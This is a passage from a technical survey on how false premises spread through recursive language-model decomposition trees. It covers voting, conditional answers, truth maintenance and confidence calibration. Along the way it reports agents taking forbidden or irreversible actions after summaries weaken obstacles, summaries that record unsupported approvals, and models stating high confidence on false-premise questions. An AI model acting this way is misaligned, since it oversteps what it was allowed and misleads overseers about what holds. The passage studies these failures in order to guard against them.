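It is less clear whether the layer would catch a false premise in a question. It checks declarative claims, but "Why did trial T find fewer falls on drug B?" only implies its premise. The layer would have to extract "trial T found fewer falls on drug B" and then find a source that contradicts it. Its verifier relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built for their own tasks, and a clinic asking about an obscure trial might not have one.

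### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against inevitable decay. It describes MAKER, a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER used a separate subcall for every move and made no mistakes.

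Each subcall received the overall strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the new position. MAKER sampled several answers to each step until one was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose each sample is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong samples agree with one another, which is the worst case. If MAKER requires a lead of *k* votes, the right answer wins with probability

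*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*).

If the model errs once in 1,000 samples, a run without voting would contain about 1,000 mistakes. Requiring a lead of three votes cuts the chance of a mistake to about one in a billion at each step and about 0.1% over the whole run.

Voting works this well because the errors were mostly random slips. In two runs on the same 10,000 steps, the model never made an error on the same step twice. A false premise is different because it is in the question, so every sample receives it. Suppose a model corrects 70% of false premises. If every sample has a 70% chance of correcting any premise, requiring a lead of three votes raises the correction rate to about 93%. But if the model always corrects the same 70% of premises and always misses the other 30%, voting changes nothing. If it corrects a particular premise in only 30% of samples, voting lowers the correction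 rate for that premise to about 7%.

That last figure assumes that the wrong samples agree. They may not if the subcall has to invent a number. For the question about Hawking's age at the ceremony, a correction with 40% of the votes could beat the wrong answers 52, 47 and 55 with 20% each. A correction is less likely to win this way on the question about falls, where the wrong samples could easily give the same plausible explanation. The system would also need to recognise that two differently worded corrections mean the same thing, whereas MAKER only counted exact matches.

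One of MAKER's safeguards could even suppress corrections. It discarded any response that was very long or in the wrong format, because these tended to contain errors, and then sampled again. This is sensible for a puzzle in which every step has a valid answer. But in a tree with false premises, a subcall might return "trial T found no difference in falls" where the format required an explanation. The system would then discard the correction and sample again.

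The puzzle shows how a shared premise can defeat voting. The strategy that Meyerson and colleagues included in every prompt works for any even number of disks. The usual rule of this kind moves the smallest disk around the pegs in a fixed direction on every other turn. With 19 disks, the same direction builds the tower on the middle peg instead of the last one. The final position would be wrong even if every subcall followed the instructions perfectly and every vote was unanimous.

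Meyerson and colleagues tested how well a given plan is executed and left how to invent plans to later work. In a preliminary system for multiplying large numbers, agents also voted on how to split the task. Voting could remove some bad splits, but if the same model proposes all the candidates, they may all contain the same false premise.

### Trees compared with one long call

A single long call accumulates errors too, so the growth of errors with depth isn't in itself a reason to avoid trees. Meyerson and colleagues point out that the call's chance of being entirely correct also falls exponentially with its length, and that its earlier output makes later steps less reliable.

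With *b* = 1, the recursion describes a chain in which each step reads only the one before. Since *s* is a probability, *bs* can't exceed 1, and with *s* = 0.92 the error levels off at about 24%. Early errors usually persist more in a single long call than in this chain. If any error in a 39-step call ruins its conclusion, the call goes wrong 63% of the time at the same error rate, compared with 54% for the three-level tree with *s* = 0.92. This rough comparison slightly favors the tree, but it leaves out that a long call can detect when new evidence contradicts one of its earlier premises.

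There is also a theoretical case for deep trees. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves that any computable problem can be split recursively so that each call needs exponentially less context than an ordinary model would need for the whole problem. But the proof is about what a suitable model can compute, and it doesn't account for random mistakes. Its trees can also be exponentially deep, and if *bs* is above 1, corruption would take over such a tree long before it reached that depth.

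In the design that Yang and colleagues study, the parent by default keeps a subcall's answer but loses the text of the subquestion. A parent that has only "52" in its context may have little reason to check whether Hawking won the prize. Yang and colleagues also describe a variant that keeps the subquestion beside its answer, and another that gives every subcall the root prompt. Both leave the theoretical results unchanged, and either could make a false premise easier to notice.

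Older experiments show that splitting a problem can help even while accuracy falls steeply with depth. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, tested GPT-3 on two kinds of arithmetic. In nested expressions, the model worked outwards from the innermost brackets. In branched functions, each function used the previous one several times, so the calculation formed a tree.

| Depth | Nested, step by step | Nested, direct | Branched, split up | Branched, direct |
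|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 15% | 22% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 39% | 4.4% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 17% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Splitting the problem was more accurate than answering directly at every depth, but accuracy fell much faster when the calculation branched. EleutherAI also noticed that a single wrong step often carried through to the final answer, as expected when *s* is close to 1. GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, so the pattern is more informative than the percentages.

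For agent systems in general, the evidence on amplification is mixed. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 configurations on six benchmarks and used a regression to relate performance to features of the systems. The coefficient for error amplification was 0.014, with an interval from −0.047 to 0.074. This shows no clear relationship between amplification and performance, but the interval is too wide to rule one out.

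*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes much more striking figures, apparently from the same study. Errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked independently and by 4.4 when a central agent coordinated them. The paper also proves that the factor can't exceed *n* if *n* agents err independently and any one error ruins the result. A factor of 17.2 would need at least 18 agents, unless the errors were correlated or the study measured amplification in another way. For comparison, the root error in the three-level tree is about 22 times *e* with *s* = 0.92, about 6 times *e* with *s* = 0.5 and roughly equal to *e* with *s* = 0.2.

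### Measuring pass-through directly

None of these experiments planted a false premise at a chosen depth of a decomposition tree and measured how often the root answer changed, so the estimates of *s* come from copied codewords, planted notices and rewritten essays. They range from about 0.3 to nearly 1, which includes the threshold of 1/3 for three subquestions per call.

A direct test would use root questions with known answers and insert the same false premise one, two or three levels below the root. Each tree would also need a matching run without the premise, so that ordinary errors wouldn't count. The test would record whether the subcall flagged the premise, whether its parent adopted it and whether the root answer changed. If *s* were constant at 0.5, unflagged premises at the three depths would change the root answer 50%, 25% and 12.5% of the time. A slower decline would mean that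 parents accept the error more often as it moves up the tree. This seems plausible because Singh and Pawar found that errors became harder to detect as agents rewrote them.

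## Does answering under stated assumptions contain the damage?

A subcall that can't determine whether a premise *P* is true can answer "if *P*, then *A*". The parent keeps *P* attached to everything it concludes from *A*, and removes it only when something establishes *P*. If a later finding refutes *P*, the parent withdraws every conclusion that depends on it. If *P* is never checked, it stays attached to the root answer, where the user can see it.

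In the clinic's tree, *P* is "trial T found fewer falls on drug B". The subcall returns, "If trial T found fewer falls on drug B, the likely reason is a smaller drop in blood pressure when patients stand up." Fewer falls was the only reason to pay more for drug B, so a recommendation to switch also depends on *P*. Before recommending the switch outright, the parent has to check *P* with another subcall, "Did trial T find fewer falls on drug B?" That subcall checks the report and returns that there was no difference. The error stops there because the parent now has evidence against a premise that its recommendation explicitly depends on.

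A conditional answer postpones the check of the premise but records that it is still due. If the parent skips the extra question, the tree returns "If trial T found fewer falls on drug B, switch." The clinic can't act on this until someone reads the trial report, but it knows what to look up. The error still gets through if the subcall leaves *P* out of its reply, if the parent shortens "if *P*, switch" to "switch", or if the parent accepts weak evidence for *P*, such as a subcall's ability to explain it.

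### Assumptions in logic and in program verification

Natural deduction, a style of formal proof that Gerhard Gentzen and Stanisław Jaśkowski developed independently in the 1930s, has exact rules for handling assumptions. Write Γ ⊢ *A* for "*A* follows from the assumptions in Γ". Two of the rules are:

- If Γ, *P* ⊢ *A*, then Γ ⊢ *P* → *A*.
- If Γ ⊢ *P* → *A* and Δ ⊢ *P*, then Γ, Δ ⊢ *A*.

Logicians say that the first rule discharges *P*, because the conclusion states *P* as a condition instead of assuming it. A subcall applies this rule when it writes "if *P*, then *A*". For a decomposition tree, it is more useful to call *P* discharged when the parent applies the second rule, which gives *A* by itself once something has established *P*. The new conclusion also depends on Δ, the assumptions behind the evidence for *P*. If a subcall had used a table in the report to confirm the result on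 falls, the recommendation would no longer depend on assuming that result, but it would depend on the subcall having read the table correctly.

Computer scientists use a similar idea, assume-guarantee reasoning, to verify a program one part at a time. The notation ⟨*P*⟩ *M* ⟨*G*⟩ means that part *M* guarantees *G* as long as its surroundings satisfy *P*. In its simplest form, the rule is:

If ⟨*P*⟩ *M*₁ ⟨*G*⟩ and ⟨true⟩ *M*₂ ⟨*P*⟩, then ⟨true⟩ *M*₁ ∥ *M*₂ ⟨*G*⟩.

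Here "true" means no assumption, and *M*₁ ∥ *M*₂ means the two parts running together. Suppose *M*₁ divides by a number that it receives from *M*₂. One engineer can prove that *M*₁ never divides by zero if it never receives a zero, and another can prove that *M*₂ never sends one. Neither has to examine both parts, so this resembles a tree in which each subcall has a bounded context. The subcall that explains the falls corresponds to *M*₁, and the one that reads the trial report to *M*₂. The parent call still has to match the first subcall's assumption with the second's guarantee.

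The method needs care when each part assumes what the other guarantees. For programs, one can often justify this circular reasoning by arguing step by step, letting each part rely only on what the other has already done. Findings about a trial have no such order, so if one subcall reports fewer falls assuming drug B keeps blood pressure steadier, and another reports steadier blood pressure assuming fewer falls, the parent has established neither.

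### De Kleer's truth maintenance system

A parent also needs a way to undo conclusions that depend on an assumption that later fails. AI researchers built truth maintenance systems for this. Jon Doyle's 1979 system recorded the reasons for each belief and marked it "in" or "out", but it could consider only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. The system in de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) labelled each conclusion with the sets of assumptions that were enough to derive it, so conflicting lines of reasoning could exist side by side. De Kleer had worked on programs that find faults in electronic circuits, which assume that every component works until measurements show that they can't all be working.

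In this design, a problem solver draws the inferences and passes a record of each one to the truth maintenance system, which computes the labels. The system keeps each label minimal, so if assumption *F* is enough for a conclusion, the label doesn't also list *F* together with *E*. When a set of assumptions leads to a contradiction, the system stores it as a "nogood" and deletes that set, and any set containing it, from every label.

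For the clinic, suppose the tree makes four assumptions:

- *F*: trial T found fewer falls on drug B.
- *S*: the textbook is right about blood pressure when patients stand up.
- *E*: the study comparing the drugs' control of blood pressure is right.
- *C*: the price list is current.

The table shows the label of each conclusion before and after a subcall reads the report on trial T.

| Conclusion | Before | After |
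|---|---|---|
| Drug B controls blood pressure as well as drug A | {*E*} | {*E*} |
| Drug B costs slightly more | {*C*} | {*C*} |
| Drug B causes a smaller drop when patients stand up | {*S*} | {*S*} |
| The smaller drop explains trial T's result on falls | {*F*, *S*} | none |
| Drug B prevents falls | {*F*} | none |
| The clinic should switch to drug B | {*F*, *E*, *C*} | none |

The report contradicts *F*, so {*F*} becomes a nogood and the last three conclusions lose their support. The textbook fact about standing up keeps its support. If a second trial, *U*, had also found fewer falls, "drug B prevents falls" would have had two sets in its label, {*F*} and {*U*}. The recommendation would then still have been supported by {*U*, *E*, *C*}.

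If the subcall might have misread the report, the system needs another assumption, *R*, that the subcall read it correctly. *F* and *R* can't both be true, so the nogood is now {*F*, *R*}. The system keeps "switch" under {*F*, *E*, *C*} and "stay with drug A" under {*R*, *E*, *C*}, and the parent has to choose which assumption to give up. This is better than getting one recommendation with no sign of a conflict.

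The labels also help when a subcall attributes the parent's premise *F* to the trial report. The subcall's answer has *F* in its label, so using that answer to support *F* would be circular. In de Kleer's system, such circular support adds nothing to a label.

However, the system treats every statement as a symbol without content. The problem solver must always give the same statement the same symbol, and de Kleer acknowledges that deciding which assumptions to create can be difficult. If a language model records "trial T found fewer falls" and "falls were rarer on drug B in trial T" as separate assumptions, refuting one leaves the other in place.

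### Withdrawing conclusions in current agents

Several systems from 2026 apply truth maintenance to language models. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) describes a program that accepts a statement only if everything in its recorded chain of support still holds. The research agent in *DeepRewind* (2026) tracks which claims, plans and draft passages depend on an earlier commitment, and rolls them back if evidence invalidates that commitment. *PACMI* (2026) places its method in the tradition of Doyle and de Kleer, but its benchmark supplies the links between memories in advance. The paper leaves inferring those links from raw text to future work.

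Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, tested how much the links help. In one of their simulated histories, an agent verifies a software library that depends on an AI model, which in turn depends on a signing key. Many sessions later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key but doesn't name the library. The agent's memory still contains a record that the library passed. Agents with an ordinary memory of separate facts published 62% of the objects whose support had failed in this way, even though every record had been true when they wrote it.

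Their system, Tether, stores with each verdict the exact versions it depends on. When the agent consults its memory, a program follows these links and changes "passed" to "unsettled" if anything in the chain has failed. Agents using Tether published 0.3% of the affected objects and made 37% fewer checks than agents that verified everything. Discarding all verdicts after any failure was as safe as using Tether but took 32% more checks. A larger context was a poor substitute for this tracking. A fact memory still let through 25% of the affected objects even when its reader could see the entire store.

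The result depends on capturing the links. When users stated a dependency in a different session from the verdict, Tether's rate rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%. The tasks were also simpler than most research questions, because a library's use of a model is explicit in a build log, while a subcall's reliance on trial T may appear only in the grammar of the question it received.

### Premises that the subcall doesn't list

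A subcall can state only the assumptions it identifies. If it already treats as fact that trial T found fewer falls, it is unlikely to list that as an assumption, so the most convincing false premises are the most likely to be left out.

Models also don't always report doubts they could have noticed. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", which assumes that only one reservation matches. By their standard, an agent may act only if, for each such assumption, its evidence settles the matter, the user has answered a question about it, or the agent discloses the doubt while the user can still undo the action. Disclosure is close to a conditional answer. In one test with a reversible action, 12 earlier agents acted after search results showed one matching record but gave a count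 of two. Eleven of them told the user about the problem in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

Newer models did much better. With the same kind of search but an irreversible action, the latest Claude and GPT models always opened the second record and then didn't act. But when the search returned one record and gave no sign of another, they acted in 93% to 100% of runs. Even a more attentive subcall can't list a premise as an assumption if nothing it reads raises a doubt about it.

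Developers already encourage agents to work under stated assumptions. For agents that should work without interruption, OpenAI's 2025 prompting guide for GPT-5 includes a sample instruction to choose the most reasonable assumption, proceed, and document it for the user afterwards. A subcall could likewise state its assumptions in its reply, provided the parent reads them before using the answer. But such an instruction covers only the assumptions that the agent identifies.

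Asking a model to state conditions doesn't guarantee that its answer will follow them. *CondAmbigQA* (2025), a benchmark that asks models to state conditions for their answers, found that models could often identify plausible conditions but varied widely in how well they used them. When asked for the capital of France, one model stated a condition about the current capital, then added historical capitals without conditions.

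The best solution to this difficulty is to have the parent list the premises when it writes the subquestion. If the parent is guessing about trial T, its notes may still show this, while the subcall has only the finished question. Tether uses the same principle, recording a dependency while the evidence for it is in view. A program could also extract the premises from the question's wording, but that would introduce other errors.

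Stating a premise can also prompt a check. In another of Zhao and colleagues' tests, a user asked agents to delete a folder whose record showed that it contained one item. When the user said nothing about the contents, 27 agents acted in 67% of runs on average. When the user added "It is empty", the rate fell to 28%, although adding the claim made agents more willing to act when it was true. A parent could similarly write "This assumes that trial T found fewer falls on drug B" above its question.

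The same tactic backfired in the reservation task, where adding "There is only one" raised the rate of acting from 65% to 78% even though the search had found two. One difference is that the folder's own record contradicted the claim about it, while the reservation claim concerned a second record that the agent hadn't opened. So stating the premise about trial T would probably help most if the subcall has to open the trial report anyway.

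### Lists that grow towards the root

Suppose each of the 39 subquestions in a three-level tree has two premises, and no call discharges any of them. Each bottom subcall passes up 2 premises, so a parent with three subcalls receives 6, adds 2, and passes up 8. The next call up passes on 26, and the root receives 78. In a six-level tree with 1,092 subquestions, the root could receive 2,184. These are upper limits, because a premise shared by several subquestions needs only one entry. But even a much shorter list would take up context that the parent needs for its own question. A user who receives an answer with 78 conditions also has little idea which ones to check.

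The parent can shorten the list of premises by keeping only those its own conclusion depends on. For example, "Which patients in trial T benefited most?" presupposes that some patients benefited more than others. The clinic's recommendation to switch doesn't depend on this premise, so the parent can drop it. Anything higher up that uses only the parent's conclusion doesn't depend on the premise either. This no longer holds if the parent also passes on the list of patients who benefited, or stores it where other subcalls can use it.

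Suppose each parent has three subquestions and keeps a quarter of the premises it receives, and each answer below the root adds two premises of its own. From the bottom up, the lists at the three levels below the root then contain 2, 3.5 and 4.6 premises on average. The root keeps between 3 and 4, instead of the 78 it would have if every premise were kept, and it keeps no more than 6 however deep the tree is. If parents keep half of the premises, the list grows by roughly half with each extra level. It stays bounded only if they keep fewer than a third.

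A program can also store the full list of assumptions outside every call's context and give the parent only the result of checking it. De Kleer's labels work this way, and he considered the method practical with 1,000 assumptions because it usually has to examine only a small share of their combinations. In Tether, the agent never sees the dependency links, because showing them was less safe and used more tokens than withdrawing the affected verdicts automatically. Turali and colleagues' workspace already records which subquestions depend on which findings, and a revised plan can reopen the affected findings without discarding the rest. Adding each finding's premises to such a record seems feasible, though their paper doesn't test it.

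### How the "if" gets lost

Even a complete list of assumptions doesn't help if a parent call shortens "if *P*, then *A*" to "*A*" when it summarises. This is a form of the confidence laundering that Shi and colleagues describe. Small losses compound across levels. If subcalls state 80% of the premises they rely on, and each later call keeps 90% of the conditions it should keep, a premise from three levels down reaches the root answer about 58% of the time (0.8 × 0.9³).

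*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests this loss directly in memory systems for agents. In one of its stories, a man named Sylas draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation. A later question asks whether he would draw one after meditating. A system that dropped the condition and stored only "Sylas draws elaborate maps" would wrongly answer yes. Longer memories helped on tasks where summarising was the weak point, but using a stronger model or retrieving more memories did little.

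Short summaries seem to drop conditions more readily than facts. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied phrases that limit how an agent may use a fact, such as "not confirmed" and "do not include in the final report". They scored how well these phrases and the facts survived a handoff, from 0 (total loss) to 1 (complete preservation). In ordinary handoffs, GPT-5-mini scored 0.95 for the phrases and 0.99 for the facts. When handoffs were limited to 25 words, the score for the phrases fell to 0.69, while the score for the facts stayed near 1.

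The wording of a limit also affected whether the next model followed it. GPT-5-mini disclosed protected information in 35 of 48 cases when told to "use discretion", compared with 6 of 48 with "please consider not disclosing". These tests were about privacy, so they are only indirect evidence about premises, but they suggest that writing "holds only if trial T found fewer falls" would be safer than writing "probably".

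A condition can also remain in the text but no longer read as a requirement. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used tasks in which a reviewer correctly identified an obstacle, such as a missing approval, and another agent had to act on a summary. One summary mentioned the approval but called it a formality, and the agent requested the forbidden action. Compressing the record over several steps weakened or removed the obstacle in 97.2% of cases and led to a forbidden action in 31.9%.

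Sun and colleagues also tried repairing damaged summaries. Agents chose a forbidden action 81.2% of the time without a repair, 73.4% when the repair named the missing approval, and never when it added a label with an instruction to stop. This result is partly due to the agents' instructions, which were to treat an explicit obstacle as binding and a caveat as advice. Even so, a bare list of assumptions has a similar weakness, because "assumes fewer falls in trial T" doesn't specify what the parent may no longer conclude. An explicit restriction would be "Do not recommend drug B until someone confirms that trial T found fewer falls."

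Summaries can also wrongly present an open condition as settled, though this appears to be much rarer. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) examined summaries that agents wrote for their successors and confirmed unsupported approvals in 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of another's. The true rates may be higher, because readers checked only summaries that a set of rules had flagged. When Chu replaced false approvals with neutral text, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. A summary that wrongly recorded *P* as established could be just as harmful, because it would also remove the parent's reason to check.

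The strongest reply is to keep conditions out of the summary. A program can store each answer with a separate list of open premises, copy that list upwards regardless of what the parent writes, and mark a conclusion as final only when the list is empty. The parent could still misjudge which premises its conclusion needs, but careless phrasing could no longer remove one. Sun and colleagues' results offer some support for fixed formats. When compression preserved the structure of the record, it still weakened 27.8% of the obstacles, but no run ended in a forbidden action.

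### When the premise is false

In natural deduction, *P* → *A* is true whenever *P* is false, whatever *A* is. By that standard, "If Hawking won the Nobel Prize in Physics, he was 52" is true, and it would still be true with 47 in place of 52. Checking only whether the conditional is true therefore gives the parent no information about the quality of the answer.

People usually mean something stronger by "if", but the stronger meaning depends on what else they suppose. In the accounts of the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if *P* had been true, *A* would have been true" is about the situations where *P* holds that are most like the real one. For Hawking, the answer 52 requires a prize in 1994 and the answer 47 requires one in 1989, and the question gives no reason to choose either year. For trial T, a different result could have come from a larger trial, frailer patients or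 a better drug, and only some of these would give the clinic a reason to switch.

A subcall should give a conditional answer only when the premise is still open. If it has evidence against *P*, it should give a corrective answer, because "if trial T found fewer falls" can lead the parent to keep working on a possibility that the subcall could have ruled out. If the evidence arrives later, the program should withdraw the conclusion without working out what would have followed had the premise been true. The clinic loses nothing, because it needs advice for the actual drug. When the root question is itself hypothetical, such as what would happen if the clinic hired another nurse, the parent has to tell its subcalls what to hold fixed, or they may answer for different imagined clinics.

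A conditional's premise can also be irrelevant to its conclusion. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) gives the example "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working." This is probably true, but only because TVs usually work. The study found that models judge conditionals by both the probability of the conclusion and its connection to the premise, though how much each mattered varied by model and prompt. A subcall might similarly return "If trial T found fewer falls, drug B costs slightly more." A parent can check whether the condition matters by asking about the price without mentioning the trial, and can drop the condition if the answer stays the same.

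## Does attaching confidence to answers contain the damage?

A conditional answer shows the parent which premise is still open, but not how likely that premise is to be true. If subcalls returned probabilities with their answers, the parent could rely less on the doubtful ones and check them first. But suppose a subcall is asked "Why did trial T find fewer falls on drug B?" and answers with 90% confidence that the reason is a smaller drop in blood pressure. The 90% may be a conditional confidence, the chance that this explanation is right if trial T did find fewer falls. The parent may treat it as a joint confidence, the chance both that trial T found fewer falls and that this was the reason.

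If the premise *P* has a 60% chance of being true, and *A* is the answer, the joint confidence is

Pr(*P* and *A*) = Pr(*P*) × Pr(*A* | *P*) = 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

A parent that reads 0.9 as the joint probability therefore overrates the answer, and it may come to overrate the premise too. The joint probability can't exceed the probability of *P* alone, so a parent that accepts 0.9 has to raise its confidence that there were fewer falls from 60% to at least 90% to stay consistent. Its only reason would be a number that is conditional on there having been fewer falls.

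Adding up the confidence in rival answers can show whether a subcall is returning conditional or joint confidence. If exactly one of several explanations must be right whenever *P* holds, their conditional confidences add up to 1, while their joint confidences add up to the probability of *P*, here 0.6. Hawking never won the Nobel Prize, so the joint confidence for every age at which he might have won it should be zero. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports such totals for questions with four options and treats 100% as the ideal, which is right when exactly one option is true. On a false-premise question, rescaling the figures to reach 100% would turn joint confidence into conditional confidence and hide the false premise.

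### Three answers that share a premise

Suppose the parent has three answers about the supposed reduction in falls: its cause, its size and the patients who benefited most. If the premise holds, each answer has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. The table compares the correct calculation with two incorrect ones.

| Calculation | All three right | At least one right |
|---|---|---|
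| Count the shared premise once | 0.6 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.44 | 0.6 × (1 − 0.1³) ≈ 0.60 |
| Ignore the premise | 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 | 1 − 0.1³ ≈ 0.999 |
| Treat the joint figures as independent | 0.54³ ≈ 0.16 | 1 − 0.46³ ≈ 0.90 |

Treating the joint figures as independent counts the premise three times. The result is too low if the parent needs all three answers and too high if it needs only one, so a designer can't use it as a cautious default. The parent needs the premise's probability as a separate number and a record of which answers share the premise. If the answers rested on three unrelated premises, each with a 60% chance, 0.16 would be correct. If two shared a premise and the third had its own, the figure would be 0.6² × 0.9³, or about 0.26. De Kleer's labels would supply the record but not the probabilities.

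Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that 90% of the answers with 90% confidence are right. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that calibrated confidence in every step doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence in the whole task. For example, a task might require two steps that both succeed if a fair coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. A confidence of 1/2 is calibrated for each step. Multiplying the two gives 1/4, but the task succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the product is still 1/4, but the task never succeeds.

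For two steps with success probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and correlation *ρ*, the chance that both succeed is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

In the clinic's case, each of the three answers has a joint probability of 0.54, and the chance that any two are both right is 0.6 × 0.9² = 0.486. The shared premise therefore gives any two answers a correlation of about 0.78, though they would be independent if the premise were certain.

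Lin and colleagues also looked for this dependence in real agents. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents carry out tasks, both models tested were more likely to succeed at a step when they had succeeded at earlier ones, and multiplying the steps' success rates underestimated success on anything longer than a few steps. On chains of questions, they found a small effect in only one of four conditions, and its interval barely excluded zero. They point out that positive dependence can't explain a large overestimate, which must come from the reported figures themselves. In the clinic's tree, the estimate of 0.16 is too low because it ignores the dependence between the answers, and 0.73 is too high because the reported figures don't account for the premise.

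### How existing methods combine confidence

An early method for trees is ProbTree, which Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) described in *Probabilistic Tree-of-thought Reasoning for Answering Knowledge-intensive Complex Questions*. At each node, GPT-3 answers the question from memory, from retrieved documents and, if the node has subquestions, from their answers. ProbTree keeps the answer with the highest score. For an answer from memory or documents, the score is the average log-probability that the model assigned to the words of its explanation. For an answer built from *n* subquestions, it is

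*s* = (*d* + *s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ + *t*) / (*n* + 2),

where *d* is the average log-probability of the words of the subquestions, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores of their answers, and *t* is the score of the parent's own explanation.

None of these terms represents a premise. The closest is *d*, but it measures how likely the model was to write those subquestions, and a model with a false belief about trial T could easily assign a high probability to a question based on that belief. Adding a term for the premise wouldn't fix this, because averaging lets high scores offset a low one. If we treat the scores as logs of probabilities, four terms at 0.9 and one at 0.6 average to about 0.83, although the parent's answer can't have more than a 60% chance of being right if it depends on the 0.6 term.

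The paper's main example contains a false-premise question. One subquestion asks who founded Harvard College, and ProbTree chooses "Massachusetts General Court" over "John Harvard". It then inserts this answer into a template and gets "Which religious order was Massachusetts General Court a part of?" The General Court was the colony's legislature and wasn't part of a religious order. ProbTree still arrived at the Puritans and then at the right date for their arrival in New England, 1630, so the false premise did no harm here, although no score recorded it.

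Later methods track uncertainty across an agent's steps. *SAUP* (2024) estimates the uncertainty of each step from token probabilities, weights it by the agent's situation, and combines the results into one figure. That figure can help identify an unreliable run, but it can't show which answers depend on which premise. *UProp* (2025) comes closer by sampling alternative decisions to separate a decision's own uncertainty from the uncertainty it inherits from earlier ones, as Shi, Zhang and colleagues explain in *LProp* (2026).

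Inherited uncertainty could capture doubt about a premise if the premise was an earlier answer. If a subcall for trial T's result returned "fewer falls" in some samples and "no difference" in others, that uncertainty would carry over into the later "why" question. If the parent call wrote "fewer falls" into the question without running that subcall, every sample would start from the same wording, and there would be no variation to inherit.

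LProp itself passes on several candidate answers, each with a weight and some of the model's internal representation of it, and revises the weights when new evidence arrives. Suppose the parent gives "fewer falls" a weight of 0.6 and "no difference" a weight of 0.4. A subcall then finds a sentence that is ten times as likely under "no difference" as under "fewer falls". By Bayes' rule, the weight of "fewer falls" drops to 0.6 / (0.6 + 10 × 0.4), or about 13%. The parent couldn't make this correction if it had stored only 0.54. LProp learns its updates from examples instead of applying Bayes' rule, but it keeps the same information about alternatives.

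Shi and colleagues compared LProp with four other methods, including SAUP and UProp, on two models and four datasets. They measured AUROC, here the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. LProp had the highest AUROC in all eight combinations of model and dataset. On one dataset of yes-or-no questions, it scored 0.80 with one model, compared with 0.70 for the best alternative.

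LProp could pass on doubt about a premise, but only if someone lists "the premise is false" among the candidate answers. The candidates stay fixed as the answer is passed on, and their weights add up to 1. If they are all ages at which Hawking might have won the prize, the weights are confidences conditional on his having won it, and any doubt about whether he did is lost again. LProp can reserve some weight for answers outside the list, which would be a natural place for "he never won it", though Shi and colleagues didn't test false premises. LProp also needs access to the model's internal states, which a parent that receives only text doesn't have.

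None of these methods gives a subquestion's premise its own probability. A Bayesian network, a standard way of recording which uncertain facts depend on which, could do this. The premise would be one node, and the three answers about falls would each depend on it. The calculation is easy, but the probabilities it needs are hard to get.

### Confidence on false-premise questions

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested Apple's on-device model, which has about 3 billion parameters and is available to developers. The model answered 69% of 110 false-premise questions with a stated confidence of at least 80%. On ordinary factual questions, its stated confidence averaged nearly 99% and distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.47). A confidence of 99% passed from this model to a parent node would therefore give almost no information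 about whether the answer was right.

Three other small models gave confident answers to only 7% to 26% of the same false-premise questions. Part of that gap could be because they stated lower confidence, since an answer at 75% wouldn't count as confident. The Apple model illustrates how poorly general caution predicts caution about premises, because it refused 18% of harmless requests to summarise a text, while the other three refused none.

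Calibration varies among larger models too. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in its most confident answers, but only about 82% of those answers were correct. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean version of the tasks and slightly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence over runs of up to 50 steps didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Neither study was about false premises. A model could be perfectly calibrated on sound questions and still, when a premise is false, state a confidence that assumes the premise is true.

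Token probabilities can measure a model's confidence without asking it for a number, but the best evidence on natural false-premise questions suggests that they almost completely fail to detect false premises. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters on 500 sound and 500 false-premise questions from CREPE, the collection of Reddit questions. The average log-probability of the answers separated the two groups with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.58. Asking the models to judge whether their own answers were true did no better, at 0.54 to 0.58.

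This is roughly the result we would expect if these signals measure conditional confidence. A model asked how martial artists break strong blocks without hurting their hands can assign high confidence to the explanation that usually follows such a question, whether or not the blocks are strong. The test compares sound questions with unsound ones rather than right answers with wrong ones, so some answers to the sound questions may also have been wrong, which would make the two groups harder to separate. Even so, these scores would do very little to help a parent detect false premises.

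Token probabilities did help when the question was about something that doesn't exist. In a test with one small model, they separated questions about invented countries from questions about real ones with an AUROC of 0.90. Wagner attributes this to the model being less confident about names it recognised as fictional. So confidence might drop in a subcall about an invented drug but not in one that contains a false claim about a familiar drug.

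### When repeated samples agree

Pandey and colleagues got much better results by drawing five answers to each question and withholding the answer if the samples disagreed too much. On 76 false-premise questions, this reduced confident false answers from 75% to 2.6%. A model that has to invent Hawking's age at the ceremony may well invent a different one each time, and the disagreement is a sign that the answer is made up.

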